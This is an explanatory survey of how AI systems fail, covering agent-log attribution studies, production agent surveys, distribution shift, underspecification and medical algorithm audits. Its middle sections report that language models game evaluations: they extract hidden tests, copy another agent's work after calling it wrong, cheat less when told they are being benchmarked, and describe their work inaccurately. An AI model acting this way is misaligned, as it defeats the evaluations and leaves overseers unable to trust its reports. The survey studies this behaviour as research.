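In ChatDev, which ran on GPT-4o (2024), agents sometimes overstepped their roles, and a subordinate would end a discussion that the chief executive should have ended. The researchers rewrote the instructions so that only superior agents could close a discussion, which raised the share of programming tasks solved from 25.0% to 34.4%. Another repair changed the workflow so that the program went back for revision until the agent playing chief technology officer confirmed that it had passed every review. That version solved 40.6%.

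These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks. Suppose the most favourable case, in which the best version solved everything the original had solved and five more tasks. If the repair made no difference, five changed results would still all go the same way, for better or worse, with a probability of

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

so the gain could be luck. The remaining 19 tasks also failed after the repair. On HumanEval, an easier set of short programming problems, the best version improved the result only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

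The other system, AG2, solves mathematics problems through a conversation between agents. Clearer instructions with a section on checking the answer raised its accuracy by about five points, both with GPT-4 (2023) and with GPT-4o. Adding a separate agent to verify the answer raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o, but only from 84.8% to 85.5% with GPT-4, which is within the variation between runs. Because the benefit of adding a verifier depended on the model, a reader of the log could correctly note that no agent verified the answer and still be wrong about whether verification would have saved the task.

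### Finding the step that mattered

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to define the cause of a failure more strictly. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose an agent has to work out how much a company's revenue grew in 2023. At step 3 it opens the report for the wrong year, and at step 6 it makes a division error. Step 3 is the cause of the failure, because correcting it and everything that follows gives the right answer. The mistake at step 6 is not decisive, because correcting it alone still leaves the wrong year's figures.

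Read literally, the rule can attribute a failure to a harmless mistake. If the agent had also misspelled a search at step 1 and recovered at step 2, the misspelling would count as the cause, because correcting step 1 and then making every later step correct would also produce success. Zhang and colleagues' annotators avoided this by looking for the most serious mistake, but the researchers acknowledge that seriousness can be subtle and even subjective.

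Three experts on agents labelled the logs of 184 failed runs on web and research tasks, drawn from 127 systems. Most of the systems used agents that ran on GPT-4o. Labelling took 84 hours, about 27 minutes a log, partly because the annotators had to revisit websites to check whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each annotator was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three discussed those cases until they agreed.

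Zhang and colleagues next asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. They gave it the log all at once, one step at a time, or in halves. With halves, GPT-4o chose which half contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The averages below give equal weight to the automatically generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, and to Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs have up to 130.

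| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was less than three percentage points more accurate than guessing. Reading the whole log at once found the step less often than guessing did, although it was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent. Accuracy in finding the step fell towards zero in the longest logs. Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not solve the task either. On the Magentic-One logs, o1 (2024) found the step in 13.8% of cases at best and DeepSeek R1 (2025) in 6.9%, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o.

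For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in each log rather than assume that a run had a single cause of failure. The annotators found 841 errors in 148 logs, or nearly six per log. The agents ran on o3-mini for research questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for repairing software, both from early 2025. The researchers also tested how well eight models could find and classify the errors. The most accurate, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025, got both the place and the type of an error right 18% of the time on the research logs and 5% on the software logs. Many logs were too long for the models to take in, and three of the eight could not process the software logs at all.

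Deshpande and colleagues' counts also show that frequent errors can be minor. Wrong formatting and ignored instructions made up 42% of all errors, but about 44% of the errors in the wider category that includes both had a low impact. Failures of the surrounding software were rare but could be catastrophic. The mix of errors is also partly artificial, because the researchers added restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors in the software tasks.

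#### Newer methods and a better answer key

All these accuracies are for models released by May 2025, so they do not show how well a model from late 2026 would do. Specialised training has already helped. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a tracing program built on a fairly small model (8 billion parameters), was more accurate than larger models on Zhang and colleagues' logs.

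Part of such a gain may come from knowing where labelled errors tend to occur rather than from understanding the failure. If 30% of the labelled errors in a collection were at step 2, a program that always answered "step 2" would be right 30% of the time without reading the logs. *Structural Baselines* identifies the labelled step's position as the main confounding factor, so it reports its scores as gains over a baseline that uses position alone. It also cites studies arguing that a failure often has no single decisive step.

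Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that the error caused to fail. Nobody has to judge the cause afterwards, which removes much of the doubt about the labels. Real failures are messier, since an agent may make several poor decisions that cause failure only in combination. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even in this collection, some runs have more than one acceptable label.

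#### What the logs imply for incident reports

Experts with the complete log are unsure about up to 30% of their labels, so causes inferred from a few news stories deserve less trust. The comparison is not exact, because choosing among three broad classes is easier than picking one step out of a hundred, and an incident report sometimes includes the findings of an investigation. But the models Deshpande and colleagues tested also had difficulty naming the type of error. The best score was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, though the models had more than 20 types to choose from.

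Totals may be more reliable than the individual labels behind them. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the Magentic-One agent most often responsible for failures, even though they were often wrong about single runs. Totals are reliable when labelling mistakes roughly cancel out. Mistakes are less likely to cancel out when the labels come from press reports, which reveal some kinds of cause more readily than others.

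### Agents in real use

The logs above come from tests in which agents mostly worked without human help. Companies use agents differently, as Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, so some of these agents had not yet reached production. Most of the interviewed teams used the leading commercial models of the time, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

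Of the 29 people who ranked their difficulties, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, more than chose any other category. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 18 points either way. The category also combines reliability and robustness with speed, computing costs and the ability to serve more users, so it would include both an agent that is too slow for a phone call and one that breaks on an unusual request. The result supports Pan and colleagues' conclusion that reliability is the main obstacle, but does not show that robustness failures in particular are.

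In the interviews, teams reported that they lacked tests covering what their agents did, that accuracy fell as tasks became more complex, and that older company software limited what an agent could do. Some had tuned their instructions and tests to one model's behaviour, so their agent broke when they moved it to a newer model, and they had to keep the old model running beside the new one. The breakage fits the definition of a robustness failure fairly well, although the model that changed was part of the system itself.

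Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check an agent's output, the most common method of evaluation, and 52% used another language model as a judge, usually together with people. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review the results. In one system, an agent suggests how to deal with a fault in running software and an engineer carries it out. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks with known answers. A team that builds an agent for insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or money is lost.

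Companies also limit how long agents run unsupervised. In 68% of 60 systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Unreleased prototypes ran for many more. A Magentic-One run of 100 unsupervised steps is therefore unrepresentative of most agents in use in 2025, and the shares of failure modes in Cemri and colleagues' logs may not apply to them. Stopping after ten steps limits how long an agent can repeat itself, and an engineer who reads the output can catch an error that a checking agent would miss.

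The limits do not prevent all of these failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in production, including runaway loops, endless retries and exhausted budgets. These resemble repeated steps, the most common label in Cemri and colleagues' study. The same paper cites an industry list that consists largely of ordinary software faults, such as failed scheduled jobs and request timeouts. These faults fit none of the three classes.

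Pan and colleagues' respondents had all brought an agent at least to the pilot stage, and the researchers expect that their own professional networks are over-represented. Their results show what teams do to make an unreliable agent usable. The 86 systems would not include one from a company that tried the same precautions and gave up, perhaps because checking every answer took as long as doing the work. Most errors that a reviewer caught in time would also be missing from incident databases, because they never reached anyone they could harm.

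## Controlled experiments on wrong objectives and changed conditions

A log records what a system did, but not what it would have done with a different objective or under different conditions. Experimenters can find out by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Their results explain fairly well how specification and robustness failures arise, but some of the failures they observe are hard to assign to either class, even with full access to the system.

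### How a score comes apart from its purpose

As an invented example, suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot and pays raters to score its answers. Every sentence adds 10 points' worth of useful detail. Longer answers also waste the customer's time, at a cost equal to the square of the number of sentences. An answer of *L* sentences therefore has a usefulness of

U = 10*L* − *L*²

The raters skim, so they notice only half the cost and give a score of

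S = 10*L* − *L*²/2

| Sentences | Usefulness | Raters' score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

Up to five sentences, the score and the usefulness rise together. If the company checked its raters on answers of that length, it would find their rankings perfect. But training pushes the chatbot towards the highest score, which is at ten sentences, where the usefulness is zero. A less thorough training method that stopped at six sentences would have produced a much better chatbot, with a usefulness of 24.

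The same thing can happen with any proxy, such as medical costs in place of illness. The proxy may track the intended goal closely over the range people have checked, but stronger optimisation moves the system out of that range.

Reward hacking is an extreme form of this, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected a high score to go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

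Longer training makes such a discovery more likely. If one attempt in 1,000 happens on a loophole, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that at least one attempt earns the high score is 1% for ten attempts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Once one does, training makes the behaviour that led to the score more common.

### Cheating by current models

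Developers now train language models partly by rewarding results that a program can check, such as code that passes tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* credits this method with many of the recent gains in reasoning, but says it can also lead to reward hacking.

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, ran into the problem in June when it tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR uses a "50% time horizon", which is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It is easy to misread as the time a model can keep working.

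GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes revealed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task disallows. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR treated these attempts.

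| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how one set of runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 3 in 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 in 6 if cheating attempts are excluded, and 7 in 10 if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. So these tasks are longer than its horizon under the first rule, equal to it under the second, and shorter under the third.

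METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. Counting them as failures may also understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published text, although METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. In November, another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), said that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

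#### Planted shortcuts

The Center for AI Safety measured cheating directly with CheatBench, a test that puts a tempting shortcut into each task. It covers ten categories of task, including mathematics, programming and office work. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the first cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. The rate for a single model also varied widely by task, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheating in 5% of certain game tasks but in 100% of the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports.

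The tasks did not expressly forbid the shortcuts, so incomplete instructions may explain some of this behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's developers, told IT Brew that adding an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control it.

That explanation does not fit every case. Infobae describes a Claude Opus model that had failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file of another agent's designs. The model wrote that looking at or copying them would be wrong, then read the file in its next command. A clearer instruction might not have helped, because the model had already stated the relevant rule. The more likely fault is that its training had rewarded good results however the model got them.

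Cheating rates from different tests are not comparable. IT Brew gives a CheatBench rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model it lists. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the same model cheated in 4.1% of cases in tests by the security company Gray Swan. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of cases. In the Gray Swan tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating therefore varies with the model and the test, and some developers seem to have reduced it considerably.

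Low rates could also mean that a model behaves differently when its input reveals that it is being tested. peralice added one line to the start of a task with a planted shortcut: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice stresses that the result is tentative because the work took only a couple of days. It also covers only one added line in one task. But it fits a warning in METR's June evaluation that if future models show fewer visible signs of bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

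A low count of cheating can also be wrong if a model misdescribes its work. On the benchmark where Opus 5.5 had cheated about 30% of the time, an automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. At first, peralice thought the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which someone who read only the descriptions would have missed.

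### Three ways for conditions to change

Unlike these experiments, in which the objective was at fault, experiments on robustness keep the objective the same and change the data. If *x* is what a model receives, such as a patient's temperature and blood pressure, and *y* is the outcome it should predict, P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of an outcome given those inputs. Statisticians distinguish three types of distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same.

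| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example on a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(*x*) | P(*y* \| *x*) | The new hospital has older patients, but the same readings mean the same risk |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is, P(*y*) | P(*x* \| *y*) | Fewer patients deteriorate, but those who do have the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and outcome, P(*y* \| *x*) | Possibly P(*x*) | A new drug lowers fever, so a normal temperature no longer means low risk |

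Label shift can make a model's warnings much less useful even though the model responds to each kind of patient as before. Suppose it warns about 90% of patients who will deteriorate and 10% of those who won't. At a hospital where 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, it gives 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones, so 69% of warnings are correct. At a hospital where 20 of 1,000 deteriorate, it gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 16% are correct, and nurses there would soon learn to ignore them.

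Each type of shift needs a different remedy. If the team knows how common deterioration is at the new hospital, it can correct for label shift by adjusting the predicted risks. For covariate shift, it may need more examples of older patients. After a concept shift, it needs records from after the new drug was introduced, because more of the earlier records would only reinforce the wrong rule. Any of these shifts can also develop gradually after release, which is called drift.

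### Familiar and new conditions in WILDS

Real changes in conditions often combine several types of shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore collects ten datasets with changes that occur in practice, such as a move to a new hospital or a later year. On some datasets it tests domain generalization, using settings that were absent from the training data. On others it tests subpopulation shift, where the settings were present in the training data but in different proportions, and judges the model by the group on which it does worst.

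The Camelyon17 dataset contains tissue slides from five hospitals, in which a model must detect tumours. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from 323 automatic cameras. CivilComments contains online comments that a model must check for abuse, some of which mention particular demographic groups.

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with three alternatives. CORAL penalises a model if the averages or correlations of its internal features differ between settings. IRM encourages features for which the same final decision rule works best in every setting. Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest error.

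| Dataset and measure | Familiar conditions | New conditions or worst group | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| CivilComments, accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The first two columns of results are for ordinary training, and the other three show the special methods in the new conditions or on the worst group. Macro F1 penalises both missed animals and false identifications and gives each species equal weight.

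Training methods designed for changed conditions did not close the performance gaps. On Camelyon17, a model trained the ordinary way scored 23 points lower at the new hospital, and all three of these methods did worse. On iWildCam, CORAL gained less than two points. On CivilComments, Group DRO helped a lot, but the worst group still scored 22 points below the average.

#### Whether the new place is just harder

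Part of a measured performance gap may arise because the new test data is harder rather than because it is unfamiliar. In one WILDS dataset, models learn to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and are then tested on photographs of North American fields. If the wheat grows more densely in North America, the task would be harder even for a model trained on North American photographs. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should keep the test photographs fixed and compare a model trained on similar photographs with one that wasn't.

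This affects the earlier hospital calculation, in which the error rate rose from 12% at the original hospital to 25% at the new one, and all 13 points counted as the robustness part. If a model trained partly on the new hospital's own records still made errors in 18% of cases there, six of the 13 points would come from harder patients and only seven from unfamiliar conditions.

The Camelyon17 comparison has the same weakness, because the 93.2% comes from the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues made the fairer comparison for a dataset of satellite images, in which models identify how people use the land. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3% for a model trained only on earlier years, and 48.6% for one also trained on images from the later years. The later images could therefore be classified more accurately, and examples from the new conditions helped far more than any of the three special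 methods.

Koh and colleagues selected datasets for WILDS in which performance dropped, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence of how common such gaps are. They list other datasets in which real changes did little harm, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and ratings of Yelp reviews by different users. They used standard models from 2020 or earlier, which are small compared with current language models.

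### Equal scores and different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that training often leaves important behaviour to chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently under new conditions.

One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for *D* days on average. In the first weeks, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

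β − 1/*D*

Early data reveal only this difference. With β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.45 and *D* = 4, it is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2 as well. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but they predict very different epidemics. The share of people infected at the peak is

1 − (1 + ln *R*) / *R*, where *R* = β*D*

In the first case, *R* is 3 and the peak is 30% of the population, while in the second *R* is 1.8 and the peak is 12%. The answer a forecaster gets may depend on the value of *D* at which the computer happened to start its search.

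To test whether this happens in larger models, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, most copies scored between about 15% and 24%. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have solved the problem.

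A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, did much better, with an average accuracy of 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones. But its results on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about 20 times that on ordinary images. More data reduced the damage, but the results still depended partly on chance. It is harder to say which conditions are new for today's language models, because their training data cover so much. Still, the change in Fable 5.2's cheating rate after one added sentence suggests that a small change in input can have a large effect on a model from 2026.

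D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models intended for real use. Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease did about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on those from a new type of camera. Ten versions of a skin-disease model also varied in accuracy on certain skin types. Chance differences in the test images could explain this variation for most skin types, but for one it looked more systematic.

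#### Specification or robustness

Under Arnold and Toner's definitions, the ResNet-50 result is a robustness failure, because each of the 50 copies worked on the kind of images it was built for and did worse on altered ones. The name "underspecification" suggests a specification failure, but the objective alone cannot explain why a particular copy did badly, since all 50 had the same objective and some did much better than others on pixelated images.

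These failures can also be classed as specification failures. The designers presumably wanted a classifier that could handle pixelated images, but neither the training objective nor the ordinary test included that requirement. In DeepMind's terms, this is a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating such requirements explicitly and testing for them, and their findings suggest that models can meet them without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. Changing the objective could therefore fix some of these failures even if the objective did not directly cause them.

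Robustness seems the better label for counting failures, because the broader reading of specification would turn most robustness failures into specification failures. But the two readings lead to different work. One team might collect pixelated images for training, while another might keep its data and use a stress test to choose among several copies of the model.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. As an example of mismatch, they cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model that learned the training data well would use the ink, so retraining with another seed would not help. If the problem is underspecification, retraining may produce a good model. Since companies usually release only one model, an investigator would have to repeat the training several times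 to find out which problem caused a failure.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to investigate a failure is to give one model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether advanced systems are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably, like a "hot mess". They used a standard formula that splits error into two parts:

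error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 90, while another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, because its answer is always 10 too low. The second model's answers average 100, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

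Researchers tested four sets of models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers per question. Inconsistent errors made up a larger share of all errors when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern remained when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. The explanation is therefore probably not just that hard questions lead to both long reasoning and scattered answers.

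That comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or more so. Averaging several answers divided the variance by roughly the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is useful for answering questions, but it can't reverse an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

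Hägele and colleagues predicted from these results that future AI failures would look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also concluded that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

#### Objections to the conclusion

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A highly capable model that almost never errs could score close to 1 if its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0. The measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors, so it doesn't show how well the model pursues a goal when it succeeds.

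The critique also disputes the interpretation of an experiment in which small models learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues took this as a sign that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. But the smaller models may have had a large bias because they lacked the ability to do the task, not because they had a different goal.

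Replying to the critique, one of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the results "a piece of evidence" and describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a different problem, in which a model's answers may stay stable but gradually drift away from the facts. Organisations that check only for consistency will not notice. The formula would count such errors as bias, but only if someone knew the right answers. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use in open-ended work where nobody does. Kinne has a commercial interest, as the founder of a method for detecting this kind of drift.

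#### Why bias is not the same as a wrong goal

Even with known answers, bias and variance do not correspond to specification and robustness.

| | Same error every time | Error varies between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | A chatbot gives everyone ten-sentence answers | An agent uses a loophole in a third of its runs |
| Changed conditions | A camera always follows a bald head instead of the ball | A model gives a different diagnosis each time it reads the same blurred scan |

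The cheating results show how large the mismatch can be. Suppose that an honest run counts as 0, a cheating run counts as 1, and the target is 0. If a model cheats in a share *p* of its runs, its average is *p*, so

bias² = *p*²

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

and the two add up to *p*. The inconsistent share of the error is therefore 1 − *p*. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on peralice's task, which gives an error-incoherence of 66%. When the added line reduced cheating to 7%, it rose to 93%. By this measure most of the model's error was inconsistent, although it pursued the score in every cheating run.

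Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Only the second is a specification failure in the narrow sense. They believe it played no meaningful part in their tasks, which had clear right answers, so their experiments did not measure how often specification failures occur. They worry that the second source could dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

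Repeated runs can distinguish consistent errors from inconsistent ones, but not a wrong objective from a breakdown in new conditions. To distinguish those, someone has to change the objective while keeping the conditions the same, then do the reverse. This is possible in a laboratory but seldom after an accident, when the system may have changed and nobody can recreate the original conditions.

### From a mechanism to a stopped project

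A successful experiment shows that a mechanism exists, but how often it occurs depends partly on the experimenters' choices. The Center for AI Safety put a shortcut in every CheatBench scenario, while many real tasks have none. A company may also discover a problem early and fix it cheaply. In the satellite experiment, training on images from later years recovered much of the lost accuracy, so a similar failure might delay a project without ending it.

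Suppose that 30 of 100 hospital projects try to move a model to a new site, and ten of the models lose too much accuracy to be useful. Eight teams retrain with local records and continue, while two run out of money and stop. Robustness problems would have affected ten projects and ended two. WILDS can help a team estimate how much accuracy its model might lose and whether local records would restore it, but not how many hospitals will move a model or how many can afford to label the new records.

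## Outside tests and field studies of deployed models

A model that runs in hundreds of hospitals counts as a success in any survey of how many projects reach production. Independent researchers can check whether it also works by comparing its output with what happened to patients. Medicine supplies most of the published tests of this kind, probably because hospitals record diagnoses, treatments and deaths whether or not a model is running, and because a supplier may sell the same model to many hospitals, including university hospitals whose staff publish research. A retailer that tests its own sales forecasts has little reason to publish the result, and outsiders don't have the sales records to test the forecasts.

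Results from medicine apply to some fields better than others. A medical model often warns a professional about a fairly rare event, and the professional decides what to do. Fraud detection in banks works similarly, so banks are likely to have similar trouble with false alarms. Programs that recommend films or write text have different users and fail in different ways. Researchers may also prefer to test models that are widely used or already under suspicion, so the share that do badly in published tests may not match the share among all models in use.

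### Predicting costs to find the sickest patients

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them extra attention. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested one such algorithm by comparing its risk scores with patients' actual health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the algorithm automatically selected patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile and flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, depending on their doctors' views.

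Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's future care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients because they received less treatment. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees doctors regularly and will cost $9,000 next year, while the other has trouble getting care and will cost $5,000. Even a perfect cost prediction would rank the first patient well above the second, so predicting cost more accurately would not have removed the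 bias.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers replaced patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. For every 1,000 patients selected, 288 places would have gone to different people. A different measure of health could change the 46.5% figure.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different prediction target. Chicago Booth reports that an algorithm predicting a combination of costs and active chronic conditions reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. This is unusually good evidence of a specification failure, because changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the measured bias. The result comes from records, however, and does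 not show that patients became healthier.

Whether it was a specification failure also depends on whose intentions count. The programmes are meant to improve patients' health and reduce costs. A health system that mainly wanted to save money could have considered future cost the right target, and the researchers thought it a reasonable choice in some respects. In that case, the model would have worked correctly under Arnold and Toner's definition, which refers to what the designer or operator intended. The AI Incident Database's wording also includes the intentions of others, which could cover the patients.

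Ordinary external validation would probably have missed this bias. A hospital in another state could have compared predicted costs with actual costs, found a good match for both groups and approved the algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they compared the scores with patients' health, which the algorithm had not been built to predict.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In sepsis, a severe response to an infection damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

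In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

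With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. It therefore caught

2,552 − 1,709 = 843 patients, or 33%

and the share of alerts that were correct was

843 / 6,971 = 12%

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

#### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms.

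The choice of threshold affects the 12%. But raising the threshold could not have reduced the share of patients missed, which was already two-thirds, and would not have changed the AUC, which compares scores across all thresholds. Jercich also notes that the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range.

Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time and whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Jercich writes that the model identified only 7% of the patients clinicians missed, but that figure is the same 183 divided by all 2,552 patients with sepsis, so the model must have identified a higher share of the missed patients. The model flagged about 38 stays for each of the 183, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment.

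#### A changed hospital or a poor target

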